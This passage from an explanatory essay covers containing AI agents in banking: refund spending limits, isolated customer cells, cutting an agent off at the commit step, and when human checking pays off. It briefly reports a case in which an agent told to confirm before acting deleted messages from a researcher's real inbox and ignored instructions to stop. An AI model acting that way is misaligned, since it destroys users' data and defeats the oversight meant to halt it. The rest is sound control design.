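Spending and rate limits work even when nobody has noticed a fault. An agent that wrongly refunded $35.00 every second would give away $126,000 in an hour. With a limit of $5,000 an hour, it would stop after 142 refunds, in less than two and a half minutes. The commit step should count refunds across all copies of the agent, because 50 copies with separate limits could still lose $250,000 an hour. A limit can delay valid refunds on unusual days. After an outage, for example, thousands of customers may deserve refunds at once, and someone must decide whether to raise the limit. A spending limit also gives little protection against payments that are too small.

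A bank can divide its customers into cells, each with its own agents, credentials and queue. If a million customers are split evenly among 20 cells, a stolen credential or an overloaded queue affects 50,000 of them. But if all the cells use the same model, they will share its systematic errors. Each cell must also be able to reject traffic from the others, or an overload could spread as it did in the Microsoft outage. Each cell therefore needs its own spare capacity, and staff have to maintain 20 copies of the system. A complaint that involves customers in two cells will have to go through a slower process.

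When these limits are not enough, the bank has to stop the agent without relying on its cooperation. Yan cites a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. In the refund example, the bank could make the commit step reject everything from the agent. The agent might keep running, but it could no longer change a balance. Staff would then have to settle any proposals still waiting.

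Simple cases may not need staff. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed program writes the answer whenever the model's output is invalid or unavailable. A bank could use such a program for complaints that clearly match one recorded fee and one recorded error.

The remaining work can be far more than people can do. At BNY's pace of about 30 seconds per approval, 20 reviewers working seven hours could approve 16,800 corrections a day. If they made the corrections by hand, at five and a half minutes each, they could do only about 1,500. A bank that has let its volume grow with the agent must decide in advance which cases to handle first, and must pay for staff to practice working by hand regularly.

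### When checking costs more than it saves

Too much checking could remove the reason for using an agent. If a reviewer has to repeat the agent's whole investigation, the bank pays for the work twice.

How serious this is depends on the task. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 corrections a day, each taking five and a half minutes by hand, for a total of 917 hours. If an agent proposes the corrections and people spend two minutes checking each one, the total falls to 333 hours. If a fixed verifier can safely decide 95% of them, people need only 17 hours to check the rest. The saving comes mostly from cases that are much easier to check than to solve.

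Mandl and colleagues recommend agents mainly for such cases. Their advice depends on how easy the result is to check and whether the bank can reverse it. The table gives their advice for each combination, with a banking example.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Refunding a recorded fee: accept automatically if the check passes | Sorting complaints by cause: check a sample or review later |
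| Irreversible | Paying an approved invoice at another bank: apply a strict check first | Closing a sanctions alert: a person decides, or no model takes part |

The objection is largely right about the sanctions alert. An agent can still gather documents for the investigator, but this saves the bank less time than letting the agent decide.

The objection is also partly right for easy cases. If a bank can write down everything that makes a refund correct, it may be able to write a program that pays refunds without an agent, for example by finding fees that followed a known error and refunding them before anyone complains. An agent is more useful for tasks that fixed rules handle badly, such as working out from a customer's message which fee the customer means. The agent can then output a short record for ordinary software to check, which leaves it much less freedom than vendors often advertise.
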